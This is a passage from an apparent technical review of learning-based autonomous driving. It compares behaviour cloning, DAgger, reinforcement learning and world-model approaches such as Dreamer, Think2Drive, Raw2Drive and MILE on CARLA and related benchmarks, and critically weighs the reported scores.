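Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran the released TransFuser v6 themselves and got a driving score of 94.5 and a success rate of 85.9%. TransFuser v6 was the best of the six sensor-based policies they tested, 6.8 points ahead of SimLingo. The result matters for any comparison with world models because TransFuser v6 is plainly a behaviour-cloned policy.

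Longer drives are much harder. If a policy has an 86.8% chance of getting through each situation cleanly, and the situations are independent, it has a 24% chance of getting through ten in a row and less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 100. Nguyen and colleagues also tested on Town13, a CARLA town with 20 routes that average 12.4 kilometres and contain about 100 situations each. On a version of the driving score that adjusts penalties for distance, TransFuser v6 scored 4.0 when its training data excluded the town and 14.7 when the data included it. PDM-Lite scored 58.5.

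### Small changes to a familiar scene

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested whether strong CARLA policies had learned to avoid obstacles in general or only the ones in CARLA's standard scenes. It used 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. SimLingo's success rate fell from 79% on the familiar routes to 55% on the changed ones, and TransFuser++'s fell from 79% to 61%. A rule-based expert completed 95% of the changed routes without an infraction, so the routes could be driven.

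Some failures were clear cases of causal confusion. At construction sites, TransFuser++ stopped avoiding the obstacle once the main warning sign was gone. PlanT 2.0, another cloned policy, went from a perfect score to zero when the cones were missing and only the large sign remained. Perception can't explain that failure, since PlanT receives exact object positions. When a wall blocked the whole road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it, all four of the stronger learned policies fell from near-perfect scores to zero.

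The policies did much better when they only had to slow down for something that looked unusual, losing about 7% on average. The test did not include TransFuser v6, whose expert removes one source of false cues by not braking for things the learner can't see. But a warning sign that always appears with a blocked lane is just as misleading, whoever gives the demonstration.

### Whether more data is enough

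Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of scale than the early CARLA experiments. Its researchers trained networks of different sizes to predict the motion of all road users and adapted them to drive along a given route. In the closed-loop simulation, some of the other road users replayed recordings, while others followed policies learned by imitation and could react to the car. The number of failures fell as a power law of the computation used in pretraining:

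failures ≈ a × C⁻ᵇ

where C is the amount of computation and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Under such a law, each tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. If it halved them, for example, a hundredfold reduction would take more than four million times the computation. Steady improvement can therefore still leave rare failures out of reach.

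The Waymo researchers also found that larger networks did better in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, and they suggest that open-loop results can be a good proxy for closed-loop ones. Their evidence comes from one family of networks that differ in size, so it does not show that an open-loop test can rank policies with different inputs or designs. In the GTA V experiment, an open-loop test ranked the policies in the wrong order.

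The benefit of adding data has diminished sooner. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained policies by behaviour cloning on increasing numbers of recorded scenes and tested them in GPUDrive, a fast simulator. Collisions and departures from the road became less frequent, but the improvement nearly levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. Policies trained by reinforcement learning had nearly converged by 10,000 scenes. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that more recordings alone will not remove covariate shift.

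### Practice after imitation

A common next step is to train the cloned policy further with reinforcement learning. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) was an early large-scale example. It combined imitation of more than 100,000 miles of recorded urban driving with reinforcement learning on simple rewards, and sorted the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered. In the hardest ones, adding reinforcement learning reduced failures by over 38%.

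Shi, Cai and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) applied the same idea to camera-based policies in *CLEAR*. They first used behaviour cloning to train a model similar to SimLingo, then froze its vision and language parts. Next, they used reinforcement learning to train a small additional network to shift the planned path sideways at four points and adjust the target speed. The reward was progress along the route, reduced by penalties for infractions. Training took about six days and 100 million samples, with 64 copies of CARLA running in parallel.

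Shi and colleagues' SimLingo baseline improved from 13.1 to 37.4 on Longest6 v2 but only from 85.1 to 85.9 on Bench2Drive. With a newer language model as the base, the final scores were 39.9 on Longest6 v2 and 86.8 on Bench2Drive. Shi and colleagues call both results the state of the art, but their comparison omits TransFuser v6, which scored 62 and 95.2 from cloning alone. Nguyen and colleagues list SimLingo at 22 on Longest6 v2, higher than the 13.1 that Shi and colleagues measured, so the gain within Shi and colleagues' experiment is more reliable than a comparison across papers.

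Practice can also take the form of DAgger, in which the expert labels states that the learner reaches. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) found that collisions caused about 80% of SimLingo's failed Bench2Drive routes, yet its training data contained very few near-collisions. They let the policy drive in CARLA and had the expert take over when ordinary braking would no longer prevent a crash but another manoeuvre still could. They also worked out what the policy should have done shortly before a collision, by testing several paths and speeds with a hand-written motion model. The model assumed that other road users would continue as they were.

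About 51,000 new samples raised the Bench2Drive score from 85.1 to 90.1 and the success rate from 67% to 73%. The Longest6 v2 score rose from 22 to 45. On Fail2Drive's changed routes, the success rate rose from 55% to 63%, so the corrections helped somewhat in unfamiliar situations too. Part of the difference may come from a newer language model, although Zhong and colleagues found in early tests that it drove about as well as the old one.

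These scores are close to those of the camera-only TransFuser v6, which used a better expert and route input but no practice. Nguyen and colleagues think their policy still falls short of its expert mainly because its errors compound and it cannot return to the route, and they propose DAgger or reinforcement learning as the next step. In both practice experiments, the gains were much larger on 2-kilometre routes than on 150-metre ones, as one would expect if the policy mainly learned to keep its errors from building up.

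Neither method uses a learned world model. CARLA already computes what happens after each action, so a world model that merely reproduces CARLA's dynamics is worth using only if it is faster or gives the policy something that practice in the simulator does not.

### Program experts and human drivers

Engineers can run an expert program for as many hours as they can pay for, and they can start it from any position, including half a metre out of its lane or just before a crash. Recordings of human driving contain few such moments. TransFuser v6 was trained only on driving along the intended route, so it did not fully use this advantage.

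Some of its other gains may not carry over to human recordings. Human drivers can't see through a van, so rewriting PDM-Lite partly repaired a fault that only simulated experts have. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach would help with human demonstrations. They adapted the network to NAVSIM, which uses real camera images, and it scored 85.4 PDMS after training on human driving. Adding CARLA images with labelled objects raised the score to 86.4, while the human drivers scored 94.5.

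Another option is to replace the human demonstrations with those of a trained teacher. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a teacher trained by reinforcement learning on exact object positions, which scored 95.8 on NAVSIM, against 94.8 for the human drivers in the paper's comparison. A student that uses cameras also beat the human score. But NAVSIM rates only four seconds of planned driving, so these results don't show that either policy would drive more safely than a person over a whole trip.

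Rowe and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training the same planning network, DrivoR, with and without human trajectories. For the version without them, they first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning in a simple simulator where copies of it drove every vehicle. DrivoR then learned from this teacher by DAgger, using images of plain boxes on a road, and they adapted only its perception to real camera images. They tested both versions in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes and can render them from positions the recording car never visited.

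The DrivoR variant that outputs a single path scored 33.2 without human trajectories and 20.7 with them. The stronger variant, which rates many candidate paths, scored 38.5 without them and 35.7 with them, and extra simulated data raised the human-trained version to 38.1. On the hardest of HUGSIM's four levels, this variant scored higher when trained on human driving (32.5) than when trained without it (21.6).

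## Reinforcement learning inside a learned model: from a toy racing car to CARLA

A policy that learns by trial and error can do without an expert, but it needs an environment where it can make mistakes. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which shares its title with the 2026 survey, tested learned models on two video games. The agent for the shooting game *Doom* practised inside the learned model. The racing car that made the work famous practised in the real game and used the model's memory only as an extra input.

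### A racing car with 867 weights

In the racing game, a car earns points for covering the tiles of a randomly generated track as fast as possible. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 drives with random actions and trained two networks on them. An image compressor with 4.3 million weights learned to reduce each frame to 32 numbers, z, and to redraw the frame from them. A recurrent network with 422,000 weights learned to predict the next z from the current z, the action and a memory, h, which it updates at every frame. Because the same moment can continue in several ways, it outputs a mixture of bell curves instead of a single best guess. Neither network had access to the game's score.

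The controller, which does the driving, is tiny by comparison. It computes steering, acceleration and braking as weighted sums of z and h:

a = W[z, h] + b

Its 867 weights came from an evolutionary search, which tries many sets of weights, keeps the better ones and varies them. All of these trials took place in the real game.

With z alone, the car wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632 points over 100 tracks. Adding a layer to the controller raised the average to 788. With both z and h, the car averaged 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game, and the spread between tracks fell to 21 points, from 251 with z alone. The best earlier entry on the game's public leaderboard had averaged 838.

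The car used a memory that had formed while the network was learning to predict, and it never compared possible futures, so the experiment belongs with the systems that use prediction as an extra training signal. The memory also holds information about earlier frames, which a single z lacks. Ha and Schmidhuber did not test a memory trained for another purpose, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from prediction and how much from remembering earlier frames.

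### Practice inside the predictions

In the *Doom* task, the agent has to dodge fireballs for as long as it can, up to 2,100 time steps. An average of 750 steps counts as solving it. The recurrent network also learned to predict whether the agent would die in the next frame. This allowed it to replace the game during training, so the controller trained entirely on the network's predictions. The best controller then survived for about 1,100 steps in the real game.

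Earlier attempts had failed because the controller exploited the model's flaws. It found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from ever firing or made half-formed fireballs vanish. These flaws were easier to find because the controller could read h, the model's internal state. To counter this, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks the next state from its predicted probabilities.

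| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller was nearly perfect in the model but did worse in the real game than random actions, which lasted 210 steps. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the model's flaws too unreliable to exploit, but too much randomness made the imagined game too hard to learn from. Finding the best temperature therefore required tests in the real game.

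### Dreamer's two-part state

Most later work on driving uses a predictor called the recurrent state-space model. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) introduced it and used it to plan ahead while acting. *Dream to Control* (2019) introduced Dreamer, a system that uses the same kind of model to train a policy. Driving researchers usually adapt a later version, DreamerV3. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues ran it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from robot control to Minecraft.

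The latent state has two parts. The memory h is deterministic and carries forward what has happened so far. The part z is random and holds what the memory could not determine, such as whether the lead car has started to brake. At every step, the model computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)  (memory)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)  (prior)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)  (posterior)

The prior is a forecast of z made without the new camera image oₜ, and the posterior is an estimate of z made with it. Three other networks take hₜ and zₜ as input and predict the image, the reward rₜ and a flag cₜ, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, for instance in a crash.

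During training, real recordings provide the images, and the model learns to make the prior agree with the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures the disagreement:

KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q × ln(q / p)

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. Suppose that z records only whether the lead car is braking. The prior gives braking a 10% chance, and after seeing the image the encoder gives it 95%. The divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90), or about 2.0. If the prior had been 30%, the divergence would have been about 0.96.

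Hafner and colleagues add up three losses:

L = L_pred + max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p]) + 0.1 × max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

L_pred penalises errors in the predicted image, reward and flag. The symbol sg marks a quantity that training treats as fixed, so the middle term improves the forecast and the last term changes the encoder to make z easier to forecast. With a large weight on the last term, the encoder could produce a state that is easy to predict because it leaves out important information, such as a pedestrian who may step into the road. To prevent this, the last term has a small weight, and both terms stop having an effect once the divergence is below 1. In the example, training would correct the 10% forecast but not change the 30% one.

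### An actor and a critic

Once the model can forecast z, it can continue a scene without images. Each imagined rollout starts from a state in a real recording. A policy network, called the actor, picks an action, and the model then updates h and draws z from the prior. This repeats for about 15 steps, which is only 1.5 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second.

Rollouts this short limit the build-up of errors but can end before a collision. A second network, the critic, therefore estimates the total reward that will follow from each state. Its training targets combine predicted rewards with its own later estimates:

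Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here vₜ₊₁ is the critic's estimate for the next state, γ is 0.997, and λ sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets. At the end of the rollout, R is the critic's estimate. States just before a crash get low values first, followed by the states that lead to them.

The actor's training maximises

Σₜ [(Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S)] × log π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + a small bonus for varied actions

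where S is the typical range of returns. Apart from the bonus, this is the behaviour cloning objective with a weight on each action. Instead of copying an expert, Dreamer raises the probability of an action that the actor itself tried if things then went better than the critic expected, and lowers it if they went worse. The first Dreamer used another route and passed the error signal backwards through the predicted states, as Nguyen and Widrow had done with their truck.

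The model and the actor keep learning from new experience, so an actor that exploits a flaw in the model soon produces real data that contradict the model's predictions. This is a better safeguard than extra randomness, but it requires an environment where failures have minor consequences.

### Think2Drive

CARLA is such an environment, but it is slow. Loading a route with its traffic situations takes more than 40 seconds. *Think2Drive* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2024) trained DreamerV3's model on CARLA and used it as a fast substitute that runs hundreds of rollouts in parallel. The policy takes privileged input, a stack of top-down drawings of the road, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, and chooses among 30 combinations of throttle, brake and steering. The reward favours a safe speed and distance covered, and penalises leaving the lane centre and steering abruptly.

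The standard method was not enough because the policy tended to settle on keeping its distance, which works behind a braking car but not when merging into fast traffic. Halfway through training, Li and colleagues reset all the policy's weights but kept the world model, so the new policy could learn quickly from a good model. They also started with simple lane following and drew half of the training samples from the last moments of episodes, which often ended in crashes. In an ablation, removing any one of the five measures they tested lowered the success rate, and removing the reset or the lane-following start lowered it most.

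Training took three days on a single A6000 graphics processor (GPU). On 390 short test routes, the policy's driving score was 83.8. Li and colleagues also trained a version with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from the simulator, and kept their other techniques. It scored 57.5 and had about 8.4 vehicle collisions per kilometre, against 1.2 for Think2Drive. On CARLA's official routes of 7 to 10 kilometres, Think2Drive scored 56.8 and the PPO version 0.7. Think2Drive always coped with a lead car that braked hard, but it succeeded only 61% of the time when it had to pass an accident using the oncoming lane, where the gap in traffic can be less than a second.

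This is close to the ideal comparison of training with and without learned dynamics, but the result depends on how good the PPO version was. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order in *CaRL* when they rebuilt both methods from their published descriptions. On Longest6 v2, Roach, an established PPO policy, scored 22 and the rebuilt Think2Drive scored 7. The rebuilt Think2Drive completed only 39% of the average route, whereas the original had completed 98.6% of much longer routes. The low score is therefore better evidence that Think2Drive is hard to reproduce than that the original drove badly.

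Jaeger and colleagues' own PPO policy is a more serious challenge. They simplified the reward and trained the policy on 300 million samples, which took a week on eight A100 GPUs. It scored 64 on Longest6 v2 without a world model. PlanT, a behaviour-cloned policy that also works from exact positions, scored 62, so even very long practice gained only two points over imitation. Think2Drive took 3 GPU-days to train, compared with 56 for the PPO policy, though on different hardware. In CARLA, then, the clearest advantage of the learned model is that training takes less compute, and nobody has shown that it leads to better driving than long practice in the simulator.

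Trial and error had a larger advantage on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded real traffic. When the other vehicles replayed their recordings, Jaeger and colleagues' policy scored 91.3 and Diffusion Planner, a leading imitation planner, scored 89.6. When the other vehicles reacted to the car, the policy scored 90.6 and Diffusion Planner scored 82.7.

### Raw2Drive and the step to cameras

Think2Drive can't drive a real car, because no sensor provides the exact drawings it uses. A camera-based network that Li and colleagues trained to imitate its policy scored 36.4 on their test routes. *Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) instead gave the camera policy its own world model.

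They first trained a world model and policy on privileged input, much as in Think2Drive. Then they trained a camera world model to have the same internal states. With e for the encoded observation and a prime for the camera version, the extra loss is

L = 10 × (e − e′)² + 5 × (h − h′)² + 10 × KL[z, z′]

summed over the steps of a rollout. Because z is random, two well-matched models could still drift apart by drawing different values. Yang and colleagues therefore draw z once, from the camera model, and feed the same value to both.

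The camera policy is trained in the camera model, but the privileged model supplies the rewards. Two nearly identical images can have opposite rewards. In one example, where a car was leaving a parking space, the same steering command earned −100 in one frame, for hitting the car in front, and +10 in another, for merging successfully. A network trained to predict rewards from the images did not converge to stable values.

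Yang and colleagues tested the parts on ten difficult Bench2Drive routes, averaging three runs:

| Version | Driving score | Routes without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.5 | 7.5 of 10 |
| Privileged policy, no practice in the camera model | 58.4 | 5.6 of 10 |
| Camera model also learns to predict rewards | 46.6 | 3.4 of 10 |
| Only e and h matched | 38.3 | 2.8 of 10 |
| Nothing matched | 0.0 | 0 of 10 |

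According to Yang and colleagues, h mainly tracks the car itself, while z mainly tracks what other road users may do. Matching z more than doubled the score, which suggests predicting the other road users was the hard part. Practice in the camera model added 25 points to a policy that already drove well on privileged input. But the camera policy also learned to copy the privileged policy's action probabilities, and Yang and colleagues did not report a version that only copied them, so the table doesn't show how much practice adds to cloning.

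On all 220 Bench2Drive routes, Raw2Drive had a driving score of 71.4 and a success rate of 50.2%, compared with 64.2 and 35.0% for the best imitation systems in the paper's comparison. SimLingo scored higher than both in the same year, reaching 85.1 by imitation, and the camera-only TransFuser v6 later scored 91.6. Bench2Drive's leaderboard gives Raw2Drive a slightly higher score of 74.4 but still lists ten systems ahead of it. The leading imitation systems had a stronger expert, PDM-Lite, but that can't account for the whole difference. Raw2Drive's own privileged teacher, Think2Drive, scored 91.9 using exact positions, so the camera policy lost about 20 points by driving from images instead.

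Training took 64 days of computing on one H800 GPU, or 40 with an existing Think2Drive model. Yang and colleagues estimate about 30 days for UniAD, an older imitation network. In operation, the world model and the policy take 2 milliseconds each, but the image encoder takes 600. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 9 metres while the encoder processes an image.

### Successors in 2026

*Crisp-Drive* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the gap with imitation learning. Its world model takes only camera images and has separate latent states for the car's own motion and for its surroundings. To limit drift in long rollouts, it mixes several earlier predicted states into each new one. During training, it also uses labelled trajectories to learn which parts of the scene matter for driving. Han and colleagues then freeze the model and train one policy with cautious, moderate and aggressive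 modes. The policy tries groups of imagined drives and learns to favour those that score above their group's average.

Crisp-Drive has a driving score of 84.1 and a success rate of 63.2% on Bench2Drive. The next-best world-model system in the comparison scored 79.4 and 52.7%. Crisp-Drive performs about as well as SimLingo, but its success rate is well below the 79.5% that TransFuser v6 achieves using only cameras. Han and colleagues also ran the policy on a real automated guided vehicle, but only at low speed.

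Other successors try to reduce the harm from model errors. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) trains the policy on a mixture of real driving experience and short imagined rollouts, whereas Dreamer trains its actor only on imagined ones. In the MetaDrive simulator, it did better than DreamerV3, PPO and SAC. The improvement over DreamerV3 suggests that model errors were limiting the policy, although Dreamer-SAC also changes other parts of the training.

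### Rewards and crashes

All these policies learned from a reward, which isn't available on a public road. Writing a good one is hard even in a simulator, where every position is known exactly. Jaeger and colleagues found that Roach's reward, which gives the car points at every moment for driving at the right speed, sometimes taught it to wait at green lights. The right speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car gets full points there. CARLA's lights are red most of the time, so the policy learned to sit through the short green phase and wait for the next red.

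Their replacement pays only for progress along the route:

rₜ = progressₜ × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Each factor p is 1 unless the car is breaking a minor rule, such as the speed limit. A collision ends the drive and sets T to 1. The total progress is fixed, so waiting earns no reward. The formula still needs a program that reliably detects when a rule has been broken. Jaeger and colleagues also had no human data on how much braking or swerving in CARLA a passenger would find comfortable.

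One answer is to learn the reward. *DriveReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the nuPlan dataset and reports that it transferred well to reinforcement learning on Bench2Drive, which was not in its training data. A policy trained with a rule-based reward alone had a driving score of only 55.0 on Bench2Drive.

*InDRiVE* (2025) adds the driving reward only after its car has explored CARLA, guided by disagreement between latent predictions. After this exploration alone, the car completed 76.5% of straight routes in the town it had explored and 75.0% in a new one. A curiosity-based alternative dropped from 68.7% to 45.2%. But the car crashes often during this kind of exploration, and it still failed about a quarter of these simple drives.

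Learning this way takes too many trials to be done on real roads. At ten decisions a second, 300 million decisions would take 347 days of nonstop driving, with frequent crashes at the start. Researchers usually run the trials in simulation instead. The teacher policy in *DriveZero*, for example, trained for about 21 hours on 96 GPUs, using 922,703 recorded real scenes, each turned into a simple simulated world. If every world contributed to every update, the policy made about 52 billion decisions, equivalent to some 330 years of driving.

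Jaeger and colleagues used no learned world model, which weakens the case for one wherever engineers can write a fast simulator. Such simulators usually leave out camera images and reduce other drivers to replayed recordings or simple rules. A policy can learn to exploit those simplifications, as the *Doom* agent exploited its model. The team left transfer to real cars for future work.

A world model trained on real recordings could supply both realistic images and realistic traffic. *DreamerAD* (2026) uses a video generator that normally needs two seconds per frame, far too slow for millions of trials, so it cuts the generator's 100 refinement steps to one, making it about 80 times faster. It also trains a reward model that works directly on the latent states and restricts the policy to physically plausible paths. The policy scored 87.7 on NAVSIM v2, which rates short planned paths with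 an extended version of PDMS.

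## Imitation with a latent dynamics model: MILE and NVIDIA's test against behaviour cloning

A designer who cannot write a reward function can still use Dreamer's predictor and train the policy on an expert's recordings. *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (Hu, Corrado and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, MILE, built at Wayve. MILE learns only from recordings, without driving during training. Two years later, Popov and colleagues at NVIDIA built a similar system and also trained a version without the world model. Their paper is therefore one of the few direct tests of what learned dynamics add to behaviour cloning.

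### From camera image to latent state

MILE drives with one front camera, a small route map and the car's speed. It learned to imitate Roach, the reinforcement learning policy from the previous section, which drove with privileged input. The recordings of Roach's driving cover 32 hours in four CARLA towns and four kinds of weather.

An image network turns the picture into a grid of features. A single camera does not measure distance, so MILE assigns each feature a probability for each of 37 possible distances. It uses these probabilities and the camera's known position to place the features in three-dimensional space. It then adds up the features above each patch of ground to produce a bird's-eye view of 48 by 48 cells. Another network compresses this view, together with the route and the speed, into 512 numbers.

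The compression makes the state easier to forecast. When Hu and colleagues replaced the 512-number state with grids of about 37,000 numbers or more, the car drove worse.

The predictor is a version of the recurrent state-space model, with a memory h and a random part z. MILE computes the posterior estimate of z from the new image and the expert's last action. The prior forecast has neither, so it uses the action the policy would have taken.

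### The training objective

Training maximises

Σₜ [log p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + log p(yₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + log p(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)]

where o is the camera image, y a labelled top-down map, a the expert's action, q the posterior and p the prior.

The first term rewards reconstructing the image, but Hu and colleagues gave it a weight of zero, so MILE never learns to produce images. The second term, with a weight of 0.1, rewards drawing the map, which shows the road, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and the colour of traffic lights. Further small terms help separate one vehicle from the next. CARLA supplies the map labels, but someone would have to add them to real recordings.

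The third term, behaviour cloning, has a weight of 1 and is the absolute difference between the policy's and the expert's steering and acceleration.

The last term, with a weight of 0.001, trains the dynamics. If the expert braked but the policy would have held its speed, the forecast puts the car closer to the one ahead than the next image does, and the divergence rises. Training can reduce the divergence by improving the forecast or by correcting the policy's action. At this weight, a divergence of 10 adds as much to the loss as an action error of 0.01, on a scale where full braking is −1 and full throttle is 1.

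### Results in an unseen town

Hu and colleagues tested MILE on ten routes in Town05, a town it had never seen, in four new kinds of weather. Over three runs, its driving score averaged 61.1 and it completed 97.4% of the route. The best earlier system in the comparison, LAV, scored 46.5 although it also had lidar. A camera policy that had learned from the same expert scored 41.6, and the expert itself scored 88.4. MILE did about as well in one of its training towns (61.4), although Hu and colleagues note that the training town is more complex than Town05.

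The comparison with LAV doesn't show what the dynamics contributed, because the systems differ in almost everything. The ablations are more informative:

| Version | Driving score | Route completed | Reward per time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MILE | 61.1 ± 3.2 | 97.4% | 0.67 ± 0.02 |
| Forecast not matched to estimate | 63.3 ± 2.2 | 91.5% | 0.55 ± 0.07 |
| Single image, no memory | 59.6 ± 3.6 | 94.5% | 0.60 ± 0.01 |
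| No top-down map to draw | 55.0 ± 3.3 | 92.5% | 0.64 ± 0.02 |
| No placement of features in 3D | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 91.5% | 0.40 ± 0.15 |

The single-image version is a cloned policy with no dynamics that also learns to draw the map. It scored only 1.5 points below the full system and 13 points above LAV. Removing the term that trains the forecast slightly raised the driving score. Image resolution mattered far more, as halving the image's height and width lowered the score from 61.1 to 43.3. At an eighth of the full height and width, the car ran about three red lights per kilometre, compared with 0.13 at full resolution.

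Hu and colleagues argue that the driving score is a poor measure here because longer drives bring more penalties. They consider two scores comparable only when both cars complete the same share of the route. They prefer the reward, which rates lane position and speed at every moment. The forecast term raised the reward per time step from 0.55 to 0.67. The term may have made the driving steadier without making serious mistakes rarer. The ± figures describe repeated test runs, so they don't show how much retraining the networks would change the result.

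### Driving on imagined states

MILE can keep driving briefly without its camera. The policy chooses an action from the current state, the model forecasts the next state, and the policy acts on the forecast. Hu and colleagues divided each drive into two-second windows and cut off the images for part of each one. The driving score hardly changed when images were missing for up to 30% of the time, or 0.6 seconds per window. With longer gaps, up to 60% of the time, the score fell but stayed well above that of a policy with no memory.

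At 30 km/h, a car covers 5 metres in 0.6 seconds. Keeping the same steering and speed might often be good enough over that distance, but the experiment did not include this as a baseline. Videos show harder cases, including a roundabout and a swerve around a motorcyclist, but they are selected examples.

The model can also predict different futures from the same start. In one eight-second example, the car drives through a green light in one rollout and stops as the light turns red in another. In normal driving, MILE updates its state from each new image and the policy responds to that state, without comparing possible futures first. Driving does depend on the model's memory, since adding noise to it lowered the driving score from 62.1 to 48.8.

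### Learning to recover without an expert

Popov and colleagues used the same kind of model to attack covariate shift. They trained on 1.2-second episodes of 12 frames. At each step, the state estimator infers a latent state from the recorded image, and the world model predicts one from the memory and the policy's last action. With some probability, training continues from the predicted state instead of the inferred one. A predicted state can reflect the policy's own mistake or a random draw, so the policy has to act from positions the expert never visited.

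The recording contains no expert action for such a position. Training instead corrects the earlier actions by passing the divergence between predicted and inferred states backwards through the whole episode.

In a simplified case, z is a single number, the car's distance from the lane centre in metres. The recorded car stays at zero, and the forecast and the estimate are bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1. The divergence is then

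KL = (distance)² / (2 × 0.1²)

Suppose a predicted state puts the car 0.3 metres off centre. If the policy drives straight on, each of the next three steps adds 4.5 to the loss, for a total of 13.5. If it steers back by 0.1 metres per step, the three steps add 2.0, 0.5 and 0, for a total of 2.5. Training therefore favours steering back, even though no recording shows anyone making that correction.

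The cloning term, however, still trains the policy to copy the expert's recorded action, which in this example was to drive straight. How strongly the policy learns to steer back therefore depends on the balance between the two terms.

The method also needs correct predictions for a car that is off course. In the earlier example with the unknown sign, the expert's recordings could not supply these. The effects of ordinary steering are easier to predict, because a given steering angle turns the car the same way whether it is at the lane centre or half a metre away. It is much harder to work out from recordings of good driving how an oncoming driver reacts to a car in the wrong lane.

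Popov and colleagues describe this mixing as a form of exploration, but MILE had already done something similar. During training on 12-step sequences, it replaced the inferred state with the predicted one 25% of the time. Hu and colleagues called this observation dropout and used it to make longer forecasts more robust.

### NVIDIA's main score

On MILE's Town05 test, NVIDIA's system had a driving score of 70.0 ± 0.2, compared with 61.1 for MILE. It completed 100.0% of the route, and its average infraction multiplier was 80.0, where 100 means no infractions. CARLA multiplies route completion by the infraction multiplier to get the driving score, so NVIDIA's average score should be about 80. At least one of its three figures must therefore be wrong or follow another definition. MILE's figures are consistent, since 97.4% completion and a multiplier of 63.0 give 61.4, close to its reported score.

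Even if 70.0 is right, the gain over MILE is weak evidence about world models, since both systems have one. Popov and colleagues also changed the image network to DINOv2, which had already learned general visual features from other images. They note that they needed only 50,000 episodes, against 242,000 for MILE. The difference in driving time is smaller, about 17 hours against 32, because MILE's recordings have more frames per second.

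The results table also lists TransFuser++, the cloned policy with lidar, at 70.0 ± 6.0. That figure comes from *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, which used a different test with four routes in Town02 and Town05. Hu and colleagues also ran MILE on four routes in those towns, without the scripted traffic situations, and it scored 64.3. These results provide no evidence that systems with a world model outperformed the best cloned policies.

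### The same network with and without the world model

For the direct comparison, Popov and colleagues trained a cloned policy with the same network for driving, including its memory. They removed the world model and the divergence term from training. They also replaced the random draws from the inferred state with its average. Both policies then drove in Town02:

| Measure | With world model | Cloned policy |
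|---|---|---|
| Routes completed without a crash | 80% | 30% |
| Distance completed | 0.9 km | 0.8 km |
| Driving score | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Reward | 3,500 | 2,937 |

The difference in crash rates looks large, while the other differences are modest. A policy can crash on most routes and still get a fair driving score. The cloned policy crashed on 70% of routes. If it had hit one vehicle on each of those, finished every route and made no other mistakes, it would have scored 72. The same calculation gives 92 for the world-model policy, but it actually scored 80, so it must also have lost points in other ways, such as by running red lights or failing to finish routes.

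The table has no error bars and doesn't give the number of routes. The percentages would fit ten routes per policy, with eight clean drives against three. If both policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The same percentages over 20 routes per policy would be much stronger evidence.

Scores also vary between training runs of the same method. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) reports standard deviations of 5 to 9 points in the driving score for three CARLA methods, each trained three times. With a standard deviation of 6 points, two runs of the same method will differ by 10 points or more about one time in four. The ten-point gap in Town02 is therefore weak evidence unless it holds over several training runs.

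The ablation removed the world model and the random sampling together, so the sampling alone might have caused the gain. Popov and colleagues report in a footnote that adding random sampling to the cloned policy improved it slightly, but that it still drifted and collided. Sampling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though they give no numbers.

It is less clear how the world model helped. Predicting the next state may have produced better features, as in other systems that use prediction as an extra training signal. Or the policy may have benefited from training on predicted states, as Popov and colleagues believe. Training a third version that keeps the predictor but always continues from the inferred state could separate these explanations.

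The same footnote says that, in the researchers' experience, training the cloned policy on ten times more data did not cure covariate shift. This agrees with the kart experiment, but recordings that cover a wider range of states might still help. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) treats the range of states in the demonstrations, rather than the number of demonstrations, as the basic limit on cloning.

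Altering camera images is a simpler way to broaden the training data. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, adding shifted and rotated views cut collisions with fixed objects from 0.55 to 0.10 per kilometre and raised the driving score from 43 to 49. NVIDIA's ablation didn't include a cloned policy trained on such views, so it doesn't show whether a policy learns to recover better with a world model than with this older method.

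### Pushing the car off course

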